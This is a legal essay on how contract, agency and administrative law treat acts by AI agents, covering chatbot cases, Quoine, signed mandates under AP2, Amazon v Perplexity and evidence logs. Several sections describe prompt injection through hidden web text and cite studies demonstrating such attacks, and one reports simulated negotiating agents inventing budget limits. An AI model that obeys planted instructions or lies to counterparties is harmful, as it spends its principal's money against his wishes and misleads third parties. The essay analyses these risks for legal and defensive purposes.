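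The text could still succeed despite slow adoption. The UN Information Service (2024) counted over a hundred jurisdictions that had enacted UNCITRAL's earlier texts on electronic commerce, some of which date from the 1990s. The Commonwealth now has a model law on digital trade meant to help its members adopt the newer UNCITRAL texts, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*. Businesses could also put similar rules in their contracts without waiting for a legislature. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft terms for this purpose, written for the European Law Institute, which had not yet approved them in May.

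### The chatbot's promise and the shopping agent's login

*Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a small claim, is the best-known case on a chatbot's words. Jake Moffatt needed to fly after his grandmother died and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. But the airline did not give the reduction after travel, as another page on its website explained. The chatbot's answer linked to that page. The airline refused to pay.

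Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. A British Columbia tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that the customer, Moffatt, had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It awarded him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

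The tribunal held that the airline had carelessly given wrong information and that Moffatt had relied on it. It did not hold that the chatbot had made a contract, so Moffatt recovered a loss rather than enforcing a promise. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026) also note in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* that the decision does not bind American courts and arose from a straightforward consumer dispute. The decision is still a fair answer to firms that want to keep the sales their chatbots make without taking responsibility for the mistakes.

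American courts have so far mostly dealt with AI agents in cases about other legal questions, and Baker McKenzie finds few judicial decisions that mention them explicitly. In *Amazon v Perplexity*, a federal court in California considered Comet, an AI agent that logged into people's Amazon accounts at their request and shopped for them. In March 2026 the court ordered a temporary halt because it thought Amazon would probably win under computer-access laws, as Comet had the customer's permission but not Amazon's. The order is on hold while an appeals court considers the case.

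That ruling concerns access, so it does not decide whether a purchase by Comet binds the customer. It does suggest a limit on what a principal can delegate, because a customer can authorise software to act for him but may not be able to make the shop deal with it.

*Mobley v Workday* uses the word "agent" in yet another sense. The court let discrimination claims go ahead against Workday, whose software screens job applicants, on the theory that Workday could be an agent of the employers that used its software. Workday is a company and can be an agent in the ordinary legal way, so the case is weak support for the idea that a program can be one.

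### Whose knowledge counted in *Quoine*

*Quoine v B2C2*, decided by Singapore's highest court in 2020, remains the leading case on contracts that machines make with each other. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017, faulty changes to its systems cut off the program that supplied most of its prices, leaving almost no orders on the exchange.

B2C2, a trading firm, ran a program on Quoine's exchange that normally set its prices from market data. When the program lacked data, it used a fallback price that its programmer, Maxime Boonen, had set in advance at ten bitcoins for one ether, about 250 times the going rate. Quoine's software flagged two customers as unable to cover their loans and automatically bought ether for them at the best available price. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for some 3,090 bitcoins. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

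Quoine's main defence was mistake. In common-law systems, a contract can fail if one side was mistaken about its terms and the other side knew. But no human on either side knew of the trades when they happened. The majority reasoned that these programs were deterministic, meaning that the same input always led to the same output, so they could only do what their programmers had set them to do. It therefore looked at what the programmer, Boonen, knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. It asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone acting by mistake would accept his fallback price, and whether he meant to profit from this. The court accepted that he did not, and B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract.

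The majority also thought the two customers had been mistaken only about how the exchange would work, not about the terms of the contract, so the defence would have failed on that ground too. The passage lawyers quote most, on the programmer's state of mind, was therefore one of two reasons for the result.

Lord Mance, one of the five judges, dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and any such trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. His test seems better suited to machines. The majority's test depends on what a programmer imagined months earlier, so a programmer who gives little thought to odd situations is quite likely to benefit from it.

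The majority's test also depends on a programmer having set the price, but no one sets the prices a learned model offers. Its developer knows nothing about bearings, and the manufacturer may have typed only "get a good deal". UNCITRAL's drafters considered a rule for finding a party's state of mind in the system's design and the circumstances in which it began to operate. They dropped it, partly because national laws differ so much, and left the matter to judges.

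### Gervais and Nay's three layers

*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes separating three layers of questions that much of the argument about AI agents mixes up. Status concerns whether something is a legal person with rights. Attribution concerns who the law treats as having intended an act and being responsible for it. Governance covers practical ways to manage risk, such as liability rules, regulation and insurance. An AI agent's order can have legal effects through attribution even if the agent is not a legal person.

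They support this by showing that the law rarely examines what people actually thought. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 American case, a man who had signed a contract to sell his farm argued that he had been joking. The court enforced the contract because his words and conduct had reasonably looked serious. Courts also find that companies intended things, though companies have no minds. When software makes a contract, Gervais and Nay find the necessary intention in the decision to use the software for transactions.

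Lee and colleagues list five factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional: how far the system acted on its own initiative, whether it kept pursuing a goal despite obstacles, whether its design encouraged people to rely on it, how opaque it is, and how risky the setting was. They caution that these factors are not yet elements of a recognised legal test.

Gervais and Nay themselves raise the objection that a law which ascribes intentions to software makes it a person in all but name. They answer that attribution applies one legal field at a time, so conduct that counts as intentional for a contract need not count as intentional for a crime. Responsibility also ultimately rests with a human or a company, and the software gains no right to sue or own property. This seems right, since a company can be liable to pedestrians for its delivery van without the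 van having rights.

The five factors are less useful for contracts than for harm. A simple script that reorders bearings for a manufacturer whenever stock falls below 500 has no initiative and stops at the first error message, yet its orders bind the manufacturer under UETA as firmly as those of a persistent and inventive agent. Only encouragement to rely matters much here, because it is close to apparent authority. The factors also don't settle which human should be responsible when the developer, the app company and the user are different people. Gervais and Nay would divide responsibility by what each controlled, which is sensible for compensation, but a contract needs identifiable parties.

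### Electronic persons

A more radical answer is to make the software itself the party. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider creating, in the long run, a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. Scholars had discussed the idea since at least 1992. It is attractive because companies are already artificial persons, and an electronic person could own a fund from which to pay its debts. The dealer would sue the agent, and no one would have to treat the manufacturer as having intended to buy 40,000 bearings.

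Gervais and Nay call personhood a blunt instrument. It suggests rights and moral standing that an agent does not need to sell bearings, and it lets the humans who control the system shift blame to it. They add that AI systems can "shape shift" into different persons. This is a practical problem because it is unclear whether the legal person would be the model, one copy of it or a single conversation. In *Robots and AI as Legal Subjects?*, Bertolini and Episcopo reject the related claim that advanced systems should be responsible for their own acts in place of their designers or operators. They consider it theoretically wrong and practically inadequate.

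Not every defender of personhood has rights in mind. Gervais and Nay discuss Buocz and Eisenberger, who regard legal personhood as only a bundle of legal rules. On that view, the 2017 proposal went wrong because it did not specify which rules to include. This makes the idea less alarming but also less useful. If the law obliges someone to put 100,000 euros behind each agent, the money protects the dealer, and compulsory insurance for the manufacturer would protect him equally well. If nobody has to put up any money, the dealer can sue the program but has nothing to collect.

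American company law may already offer something close. Gervais and Nay write that in several states an AI system can lawfully operate a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. A dealer who contracts with such a company has a legal person to sue, and can ask about its assets beforehand, as with any unfamiliar firm.

### Agency law by analogy

The other main rival approach applies the rules for human agents to software without giving it rights. Gervais and Nay lean this way when they treat AI systems as "non-personal agents". They argue that a principal who grants a broad mandate takes the risk of how the agent uses it, because principals are often better placed than the other side to understand the systems they deploy. This is plausible for a manufacturer but doubtful for the traveller, who probably knows less about AI than the airline does.

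The principal's instructions matter under the analogy to human agents but largely don't under the tool theory. However, a human agent who claims powers he doesn't have can generally be liable to the third party, while software can't, so whenever the analogy releases the principal, the third party is left without a remedy. Human agents also owe their principals loyalty and can lose their commission or job, which is part of why the law lets people trust agents with so much discretion.

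### An agent that buys too much

Suppose the manufacturer told its agent never to order more than 5,000 bearings, and the agent orders 40,000 at 80 cents each. The dealer does not know about the limit. The difference between the theories is 28,000 euros, the price of the 35,000 bearings above the limit.

If the agent is a tool, the order binds the manufacturer for the full 32,000 euros, subject to the law of mistake. The Model Law also attributes the order to the manufacturer. Where a state has enacted article 8, the outcome depends on the dealer. A dealer that has sold the manufacturer 4,000 bearings a month for two years should realise that something is wrong with an order for 40,000, and can't enforce it if the manufacturer could not reasonably have expected it. A new dealer would have no reason to suspect that anything was wrong.

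Agency law treats the old dealer in much the same way. By letting the agent place the regular orders, the manufacturer has led him to believe that the agent may place them, but probably not orders for ten times the usual amount. The results differ for the new dealer. The agent lacked actual authority, and the manufacturer has dealt with this dealer only through the agent. A court might find apparent authority in the purchasing account that the manufacturer gave the agent. If not, the dealer bears the loss. The tool theory seems fairer here, because the dealer had no way to foresee the loss, while the manufacturer could have prevented it with a limit in the payment system.

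The result is harsher on the traveller. He set a limit of 200 euros, the agent paid 340, and the airline had no reason to suspect anything, so even article 8 doesn't help him. He may have a claim against the company that sold him the agent, and the Model Law expressly does not affect that claim. The result is probably still right between him and the airline, but that depends on whether he can hold the seller responsible in practice.

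### An agent that the other side misleads

A seller might hide text in a product page, invisible to human visitors, that tells AI agents to add a warranty for 90 euros. The manufacturer's agent adds it. On the tool theory the order is again the manufacturer's, but the seller has cheated, and most legal systems let a victim of fraud escape the contract. However, fraud usually requires that the victim relied on the deception, and nobody at the manufacturer read the page. If the law treats the agent's order as the manufacturer's act, it should treat the agent's reliance as the manufacturer's too, because otherwise the seller could hold the manufacturer to a contract obtained by deception.

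Article 8 seems to fit this case because the seller knew that the manufacturer didn't expect the warranty, but it also requires that the manufacturer could not reasonably have expected the agent's action. AI agents are known to be vulnerable to hidden instructions, so the seller could argue that any firm using one should expect it to be fooled sometimes. That argument would reward the seller for using a well-known trick. The guide points to a better reading, since it directs courts to the circumstances of the particular action at the time. A firm can know that agents are sometimes fooled and still have no reason to expect this warranty on this order.

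The case is harder if a stranger planted the text in a customer review and the seller is as innocent as the buyer. The buyer then loses under article 8 unless the seller should have known. A seller who has already received ten complaints about unwanted warranties should have known and, unlike the buyer, can delete the review.

Customers can mislead a firm's agent as well. If someone talks a car dealer's chatbot into selling him a new car for one euro, he knows that the dealer doesn't mean it, and neither article 8 nor the ordinary law of mistake should help him keep the car. The promise Moffatt received from a chatbot, by contrast, was plausible. The two chatbots may have gone wrong in much the same way, but the law distinguishes the cases by whether the customer could tell that the firm didn't mean what its chatbot said.

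### Two agents that contract with each other

A legal system that follows section 14 of UETA or article 5 of the Model Law will not refuse to recognise a contract merely because both sides used machines. It is harder to know what AI agents will do when they negotiate. Gervais and Nay ran 100 simulations in which two AI agents with opposing goals negotiated a software licence without a template. All 100 ended in agreement, typically in less than half the permitted rounds. The agents produced terms that their instructions had not mentioned. They also lied, inventing budget ceilings and cost constraints without being told to.

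This was a simulation, and an AI coding tool largely designed, ran and first evaluated it. But it shows that a firm can't safely assume its agent will bluff only when told to. Under agency law, a principal generally answers for false statements that an agent makes within the scope of its authority, so a firm that licenses software relying on an invented budget ceiling may have a remedy. The perfect rate of agreement could also be a warning, because a human negotiator sometimes walks away, and a principal might have preferred that to some of the 100 deals.

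Frankfurt Kurnit doubts whether a consumer whose agent clicks "I accept" on a shop's terms has had notice of them or given informed consent. The tool theory treats the click as the consumer's own. That is less of a fiction than it appears, since many people click without reading, but someone clicking for herself could at least have noticed an outrageous clause printed in red.

The hardest question is what each side knew. Suppose a dealer's agent loses its price feed and offers bearings at 8 cents instead of 80, and the manufacturer's agent buys 40,000 within two seconds. The dealer wants to get out of the contract, arguing that the manufacturer must have noticed the mistake. On the approach in *Quoine*, a court would look at what the programmer knew and find that nobody on the manufacturer's side had thought about the matter, so the contract would probably stand. On Lord Mance's approach,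 the dealer could get out of it, because anyone in the trade who saw the deal would recognise a misplaced decimal point.

A third approach is to apply agency law by analogy. The law normally treats a principal as knowing what its agent learned on the job, and many AI agents write out their reasoning as they work. If the manufacturer's agent had noted that the price looked like an error and that it should buy quickly, a court could treat the manufacturer as having known. But a model's written reasoning is not a reliable account of why it acted, and a firm could stop keeping the notes to avoid creating this evidence. Lord Mance's test avoids both problems because it requires only the price and the going rate.

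## Signatures and seals: proving where an act came from

Nobody in *Quoine* disputed whose program had sold the ether, because B2C2 traded through an account on the exchange. Outside a closed platform, the source of a message can be the first thing in dispute. The baker could not tell by reading her 250-euro fine whether it was real or a swindler's copy, and a hotel that gets a booking from an AI agent has little more at first than a message with a guest's name.

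### What a signature is for

When a tenant signs a lease, the signature identifies her and shows that she agrees. It also ties her agreement to a particular text, but only weakly, since a dishonest landlord can replace page two. A wax seal showed whose household a letter came from and that nobody had opened it. It did not prove that the master agreed to the letter, since a clerk could press the seal onto one he had never read.

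A machine-made letter resembles the sealed one. A computer can prove a document's source and protect its text much better than ink can, but it can't show that anybody agreed to a particular letter, because in a fully automated procedure nobody has read it. The lack of agreement matters little for a fine, which binds without anyone's consent, but an AI agent's signature has to be traceable to something its principal agreed to.

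Electronic signing uses two related numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. The signing program reduces the document to a short fingerprint, called a hash, and combines it with the private key. Anyone with the public key can then check the result against the document. If somebody changes 250 euros to 2,500, the fingerprint changes and the check fails. A successful check shows only that the holder of the private key signed this text. A certificate connects the key to a name. In it, a trusted body vouches that the key belongs to, say, the tax office.

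### German, Austrian and Spanish decisions without a signature

Section 37 of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act normally requires a written decision to carry the signature or printed name of the authority's head, a deputy or someone they have authorised. A machine-made decision needs neither, but the authority must still identify itself. It may also state the content in code if it explains the code clearly enough for the recipient to understand the decision.

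The section doesn't require any way of checking that the named authority sent the letter. That was probably a tolerable risk in 1976, when few people could produce a convincing computer-printed form, but now anyone with an old notice and a printer can.

A 2002 reform of German law recognised electronic decisions, but according to Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, it never took effect in practice because it originally depended on a digital signature that only notaries and lawyers had to have. Since January 2024, an authority has been able to replace the written form with its own qualified electronic seal, so no official needs a personal signature.

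Only public bodies may use Austria's official signature (*Amtssignatur*), an electronic signature or seal whose certificate marks the holder as a public body. The document displays an emblem that the authority has published as its own and a note that it carries the official signature. The emblem alone does not prove the document's origin, because anyone can copy it. The authority has to provide the means of checking the signature.

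Austrian authorities had largely stopped naming the approving official in their letters before the new law on automated decisions. In *RS Vwgh 2026/7/2 Ra 2026/15/0087* (2026), the Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof) repeated its 2019 view that a decision with the official signature does not have to name the person who approved it. The same applies to a printout of such a decision, or a copy of the printout. An official within the authority still had to approve the decision, but the recipient could not see who.

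Section 18a removes that approval too. Under the June bill, Nationalrat's *Bundesgesetz, mit dem das Allgemeine Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz 1991 und das Verwaltungsstrafgesetz 1991 geändert*, the notice of automation accompanies the official signature on each copy. The signature shows the recipient that the decision came from the authority, and the notice adds that nobody there approved it individually.

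In Spain, article 42 of Law 40/2015 lets authorities sign automated acts with either an electronic seal based on a qualified certificate or a secure verification code printed on the document. The recipient can enter the code on the authority's official website to see the original. For acts in which a public employee takes part, article 43 relies instead on the signature of the office-holder or employee, so the kind of signature is a clue to who decided.

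Suppose the driver with the electric car gets a paper fine for entering the low-emission zone. She can type in the code and compare the town's version with hers. This requires no special software, but she has to find the real website, and a swindler who can forge the fine can also print a false web address and code. The code also shows her only the version the town holds today. With a seal, she could check her own electronic copy years later, even if the town had altered or deleted the original. Using both would protect residents against swindlers and against poor record-keeping by the town.

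### A person's signature and an organisation's seal

The Spanish seal follows a distinction in eIDAS, the EU's 2014 regulation on electronic identification and trust services. Under eIDAS, only a human being can make an electronic signature, and only an organisation with legal personality can create an electronic seal.

A qualified signature, the most secure kind, has the same legal effect as a handwritten one, while a qualified seal carries a presumption that the data are intact and that their stated origin is correct. If a dealer holds an order for 40,000 bearings with the manufacturer's qualified seal, he doesn't have to prove that it came from the manufacturer. To dispute its origin, the manufacturer would have to produce evidence, for example that somebody had broken into its systems. The presumption doesn't cover whether the purchasing software had authority to order so many.

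For signatures above the basic level, the signatory must be able to keep the signing key under his sole control. For the corresponding seals, the organisation only has to control the key, because several employees and machines may have to use the same seal. This makes seals well suited to automation.

An AI agent cannot be a signatory or the creator of a seal, because it is not a human being or an organisation. A firm can get round this by letting the agent's software apply the firm's seal. A private traveller has no seal, and if he gives the agent his signing key, he loses the sole control on which his signature's legal value depends. He needs a way to let the agent sign for him while keeping its acts distinguishable from his own.

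### An agent's own key and a signed mandate

In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) say an outsider should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human, and that the human has allowed it to do what it is doing. They propose giving the agent a credential that contains an identifier for that particular agent, its permissions and a cryptographic link to the person who granted them. The link might lead to an email account or a stronger form of identity.

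They compare this to letting a calendar app read one's appointments through a limited permission instead of a shared password. They use a flight booking to show why a prompt is not enough. A traveller could paste his card number into the conversation and tell the agent to keep to a budget, but then only the agent's reliability would protect him. If the booking service itself enforces a spending limit, a confused or manipulated agent cannot exceed it there.

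A mandate records the power that a principal grants to an agent, and the principal signs it with his own key. A useful mandate names the agent's public key and states the limits of the agent's power and an expiry date. The agent signs each order with its own private key. Anyone who receives an order can trace it from the agent's signature to the mandate, and from the mandate to the principal. Because the process is automated, the principal does not assent to each order individually, but he gave his assent when he signed the mandate.

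Expiry dates matter because, as *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) points out, agents are meant to use these permissions on their own, with no user logged in who might notice a mistake.

Revoking the agent's permission is harder. If the traveller finds a friend to stay with and no longer wants the agent to book a room, deleting the app may not be enough, because copies of the mandate still exist. Under an old German civil law rule for paper documents, a principal whose agent shows a signed power of attorney remains bound until he gets the document back or has it declared void, unless the other side knew or should have known that the power had ended. Nobody can hand back a computer file, because every copy is as good as the original.

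The hotel could instead check an online register of cancelled mandates before it accepts a booking. Similarly, EU law requires qualified certificate providers to publish a revocation within 24 hours of the request. That is slow for software that can buy something in two seconds. A mandate that expires after a few hours is probably better protection for a single hotel room, but a manufacturer whose agent buys bearings all year needs the register.

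### A hotel room for at most 300 euros

In 2025, Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of rules for purchases by AI agents. An April 2026 version added rules for purchases that the user does not watch. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh et al., 2026) describes its steps, and a hotel booking shows how they work.

The traveller wants a room in Lisbon for the night of 12 June and will pay at most 300 euros. His agent drafts two "open" mandates. The checkout mandate, for the hotel, covers one room in Lisbon for that night. The payment mandate, for the company that holds his card details, covers one payment of up to 300 euros. Both contain an expiry date and the agent's public key. He approves the text on a phone screen that no language model controls. The mandates are then signed, either with his own credential or with a key held by a provider that vouches for his approval,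 and he can close the app.

The agent finds a room for 270 euros, and the hotel signs its offer. The agent writes a "closed" version of each mandate that covers only this offer and contains the offer's hash, and signs each one with its own private key. It sends the payment mandates to the card company, which checks them and issues a payment token, a code that works only for this purchase. The hotel receives the checkout mandates and the token.

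| What the hotel checks | What a successful check proves |
|---|---|
| The hash in the closed mandate matches the offer it signed | The agent accepted this room on these terms, and nobody changed them on the way |
| The signature on the open mandate is valid | The traveller's key approved these limits, or a provider the hotel trusts vouches that he did |
| The agent's signature fits the key named in the open mandate | The order came from the agent he chose, not from a program that had copied the mandate |
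| The city, the date and the number of rooms fall within the limits | The order fits the permission as written |
| The mandate has not expired, and nobody has used the order before | Nobody is replaying an old order |
| The payment token is valid for this booking | The card company accepted 270 euros as within the cap |

In this version the hotel never sees the 300-euro cap, because the payment mandate goes to the card company. This helps the traveller, since a hotel that knew his limit would have a reason to quote 299 euros. The hotel and the payment company then issue receipts that refer to the closed mandates, so each can later show what it accepted.

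The traveller's agent also has to establish that the signing key belongs to the real hotel. A fake hotel could sign a fake offer with its own key, and all the hashes would match. South and colleagues give a similar example, in which a hospital's agent and an insurer's agent settle a claim and an impostor could pose as the hospital.

A visible limit can also change who bears the loss when an agent goes too far. The new dealer in the bearings example had no way of knowing that the manufacturer had capped orders at 5,000. If the agent had to present a mandate stating that cap, the dealer could hardly argue that he had reasonably believed the agent could order 40,000. A principal who keeps a limit secret for bargaining reasons gives up this protection against the seller and has to rely on the card company to enforce the limit.

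### Stolen keys and shared accounts

A thief who steals the agent's private key and the mandates can book one room in Lisbon for at most 300 euros before the mandates expire. If he steals the traveller's key, he can write new mandates for any amount, and they will pass every check that depends on the signature. So it is safer to give the agent its own key than to lend it the principal's.

A valid signature made with a stolen key does not automatically bind the victim. In a related case in 2011, a man had used a woman's eBay account to offer restaurant equipment without her knowledge, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that her failure to protect her login details did not by itself make her party to a contract. The rules of agency would have bound her if, for example, she had knowingly tolerated what he did. UETA's attribution rule supports the same conclusion. In practice, though,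 the victim may have to explain convincingly how somebody else came to use the key, and a firm certainly has to if the EU presumption applies to its stolen seal.

The date of the theft matters too. If the firm revokes its certificate on Tuesday, Monday's orders should remain valid, but a thief can backdate an order by setting his computer's clock to Monday. An independent timestamp prevents this if the recipient requires one.

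A stolen government seal would be worse, because a thief with the tax office's key could send out thousands of fines that pass the electronic check. The fines would not be administrative acts, since the office never issued them, but people would pay them. The Spanish code would make this harder, because the thief would also have to get the false fines into the authority's own database.

Shared accounts are a more ordinary problem. If the traveller gives his agent the password to a hotel website, the hotel cannot tell from the booking which choices were his and which were the agent's. If he later claims that the agent exceeded its instructions, neither he nor the hotel can prove whether it did. In a firm, five buyers and an agent may all use one purchasing login. This matters little to the dealer, because the order came from the firm's account either way, but the firm may never find out who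 placed it.

South and colleagues describe a doctor's AI agent that logs into a telemedicine portal with basic credentials. The portal assumes the agent can do everything a doctor can and gives it all the patient's records, including a video it can't process. The agent recommends a diagnosis from the text alone, and the doctor overlooks its standard caveat. If the credential had identified the agent and its limitations, the portal could have asked a human to review the video. Identity alone may therefore not be enough, since the other party sometimes also needs to know what the agent can't do.

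### A valid signature on a booking nobody wanted

The traveller asked for "somewhere quiet near the centre". His agent turned this into "one room in Lisbon, 12 June, up to 300 euros", and he approved it without noticing that it left out both conditions. Hidden text on a hotel website then steered the agent to a 299-euro room above a nightclub. Every check in the table succeeds, because the booking fits the mandate he approved.

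Aviv and colleagues studied this weakness. AP2 protects the mandates after signing but not the search results, messages and tool outputs from which the agent builds the purchase. They catalogued 48 threats, rated eight as high risk in at least one type of deployment, and demonstrated attacks covering all eight. They had to build their own test system because no complete public deployment of AP2 existed, so their results show that the attacks are possible but not how often they happen. They conclude that valid signatures alone do not ensure that a purchase reflects the user's intent.

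They also report that, in earlier work on the protocol's first version, Debi and colleagues used malicious content to manipulate a shopping agent's rankings and extract user data despite the signed mandates.

Narrower mandates help somewhat. The traveller could also require a minimum guest rating and free cancellation, and the hotel could check both. But each condition takes time and excludes rooms he might have liked, and at some point he might as well book the room himself. Free cancellation is probably the most useful condition, because it limits the damage from mistakes he did not foresee.

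Government seals have the same limit. A seal on the baker's fine would have proved that the tax office sent it, even though the scanning contractor's date was wrong. The letter to Mr Pintarich was also genuine, and an electronic signature on it would not have changed the dispute about what it decided. A signature makes a mistake harder to deny, which helps the recipient if the mistake favours her and harms her if it does not.

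### Sub-agents and broken chains

Suppose the traveller's agent passes the search to a specialist hotel agent, which uses a third program to make the booking. The hotel receives an order signed with the third program's key, but the mandate names only the traveller's own agent. Under AP2 the hotel should refuse the order, which protects the traveller from an unauthorised booking but leaves him without a room. An easy workaround is for his agent to share its private key with the other two programs, but then nobody can tell which of the three placed the order.

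A better solution is to record each step. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) proposes to extend OpenID Connect, a standard that lets websites verify logins through another service. The delegator first proves its identity to an authorisation server, which checks that it has the powers it wants to pass on. The server then issues the new agent a token that states who delegated, for what purpose, with what limits and through which earlier steps. The hotel could follow the chain from the booking program back to the traveller. If one company in the middle did not record its step, the hotel would have a valid signature from the program but could not prove the program's connection to the traveller.

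Limits can also fail when an agent splits its task. If the traveller's agent sends out two helpers, each with a copy of the 300-euro permission, they may each book a room at a different hotel. Neither hotel can see the other's booking, so only the card company can notice that the total has reached 540 euros. AP2 requires verifiers to enforce such cumulative limits, but a verifier can do this only if it sees all the payments.

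Courts have yet to settle who is responsible in such cases. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) reported in June that they had not fully arrived, but that Frankfurt Kurnit expects chains of agents from different vendors to make responsibility much harder to assign. Human agency law offers a starting point. An agent generally needs the principal's express or implied permission to appoint a sub-agent, so a traveller who signs a mandate for one agent has not clearly agreed to the use of three.

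### Must an agent identify itself? *Amazon v Perplexity*

A hotel can ask for a mandate only if it knows it is dealing with an agent. The shopping agent in *Amazon v Perplexity* is Comet, an assistant built into the AI company Perplexity's browser. PPC Land's *amazon sues perplexity over covert ai agent access to marketplace* reports that Amazon's complaint stated that all AI agents must act transparently in its store and that Comet was not allowed there. Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and alleges that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that evaded it. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that Amazon sued that November, accusing Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for someone.

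Perplexity says an agent inherits its user's permissions (Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall* summarises both sides). In its April 2026 brief, covered in Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026), it argued that an agent told to shop acts no differently from a person with a web browser. This is a good answer to whether the customer has allowed the purchase, but a weaker one for a shop that wants to know whether a human or a program is using the account.

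On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, set aside the March order against Comet, an order that had never taken effect (Ballard Spahr, 2026). The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, applies to a person who accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges called the assistant "a tool, not a person" and held that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers.

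That conclusion depended partly on how the data travelled. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the assistant takes screenshots on the user's own computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions but do not communicate directly with Amazon's. The result might be different for an agent that did communicate directly with Amazon's servers, or that had greater autonomy. Relying on the data's route is defensible for a law about access to computers, but it would be a poor way to decide whose purchase it is, because the customer asks for the same thing whether the agent runs on his laptop or in a data centre.

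McCarthy (2026) reports in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the judges also worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. They confined the ruling to computer access and left other claims open. In particular, they did not decide whether an agent has to identify itself. According to a footnote, Amazon remains free to regulate access through its terms of service for users. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's post, asks where this leaves customers. If it is they who access the store, they may also be breaking its terms.

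On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. The court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the lower court, accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, Constantin reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). If the accusation concerns how Comet's traffic flows and proves true, it could undermine the August ruling.

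Amazon had also begun to block Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, the evening before. It complained that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta has said Muse cannot see people's passwords. The message shown to Muse users relied on Amazon's conditions of use, and Constantin notes that both of Amazon's moves rest on contract law rather than hacking law. So for now, the clearest duty to identify an agent comes from the terms the customer accepted.

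Public law is stricter in this respect, at least in Austria, where a fully automated decision must carry a notice. The EU's AI Act requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious. But a shop's server is not a person, so the rule gives Amazon little help against Comet.

Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which deal openly with restaurants and accept that a restaurant may refuse. The comparison is partly fair, because shops have good reasons to want to know when a buyer is automated, including fraud and returns. But Amazon has its own shopping assistant, Rufus, and critics suspect that Amazon's rules serve to keep out competitors. A signed mandate could show Amazon that the customer had authorised the purchase without necessarily revealing who made the agent, but it would not settle whether Amazon may turn the agent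 away. As long as a large shop can block every agent that identifies itself, agent makers have a strong reason to keep their agents anonymous.

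## Logs: proving what the machine did and who authorised it

The signatures on the traveller's booking are valid, but they contain nothing about the hidden text that steered his agent to a room above a nightclub. He can prove the text's role only if somebody kept a log, which is a record, made as events happen, of what a system received, what it did and what authority it had.

### What a record can prove

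A record of a machine-made act can help to prove that an authority or firm issued it, how the machine arrived at its content, or who authorised the machine to issue it. A copy of the notice and a posting record prove that the tax office issued the baker's late-filing fine. To explain why the fine was 250 euros, the office also needs the filing date that the computer read, the table of fines and the version of the program that ran that night. Proving authorisation requires a separate record, such as a signed decision by the head of the office approving that version for late-filing fines.

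Many systems record only inputs and outputs. In the baker's case, such a log would show that the computer read a filing date of 9 March and produced a fine of 250 euros. This helps her a great deal, because she can compare the date with her own receipt. But the log omits authorisation, as HMRC's thin printouts did in *Marano*, and doesn't show how the computer got from the date to the fine. If the system is rule-based and the office has kept the old program, it can recover those steps by running the program again on the same input. A learned model may produce a different result on the second run, and even an identical result would not show which part of the input mattered.

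### The English presumption that computers work

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required an English prosecutor who relied on a computer printout to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the printout. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) reproduces the section. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended its repeal. Courts now presume that a computer was working correctly, but if the defence can show that the software may have gone wrong, the prosecution has to prove that it hadn't.

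*The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, an article on Bentham's Gaze, a University College London research blog, traces the presumption to an older one about mechanical instruments. The presumption is meant to save the time and expense of proving the obvious, and in principle the threshold for rebutting it is low. It makes good sense for a station clock, because clocks tend to go wrong in ways that people notice, and anyone can compare one with another. But software can handle a million transactions correctly and fail on one rare combination, and the person it harms may have no other record to challenge it with.

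### Horizon

The state-owned Post Office began installing the Horizon accounting system in its branches in 1999. Sub-postmasters, who ran the branches as their own businesses, had to pay the difference when they held less cash than Horizon recorded. The Post Office prosecuted many of them for theft, fraud or false accounting over shortfalls that the software had caused. The Ministry of Justice refers to hundreds of wrongful convictions. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) cites a reported figure of more than 900 convictions between 1999 and 2015, which Parliament quashed by statute in May 2024.

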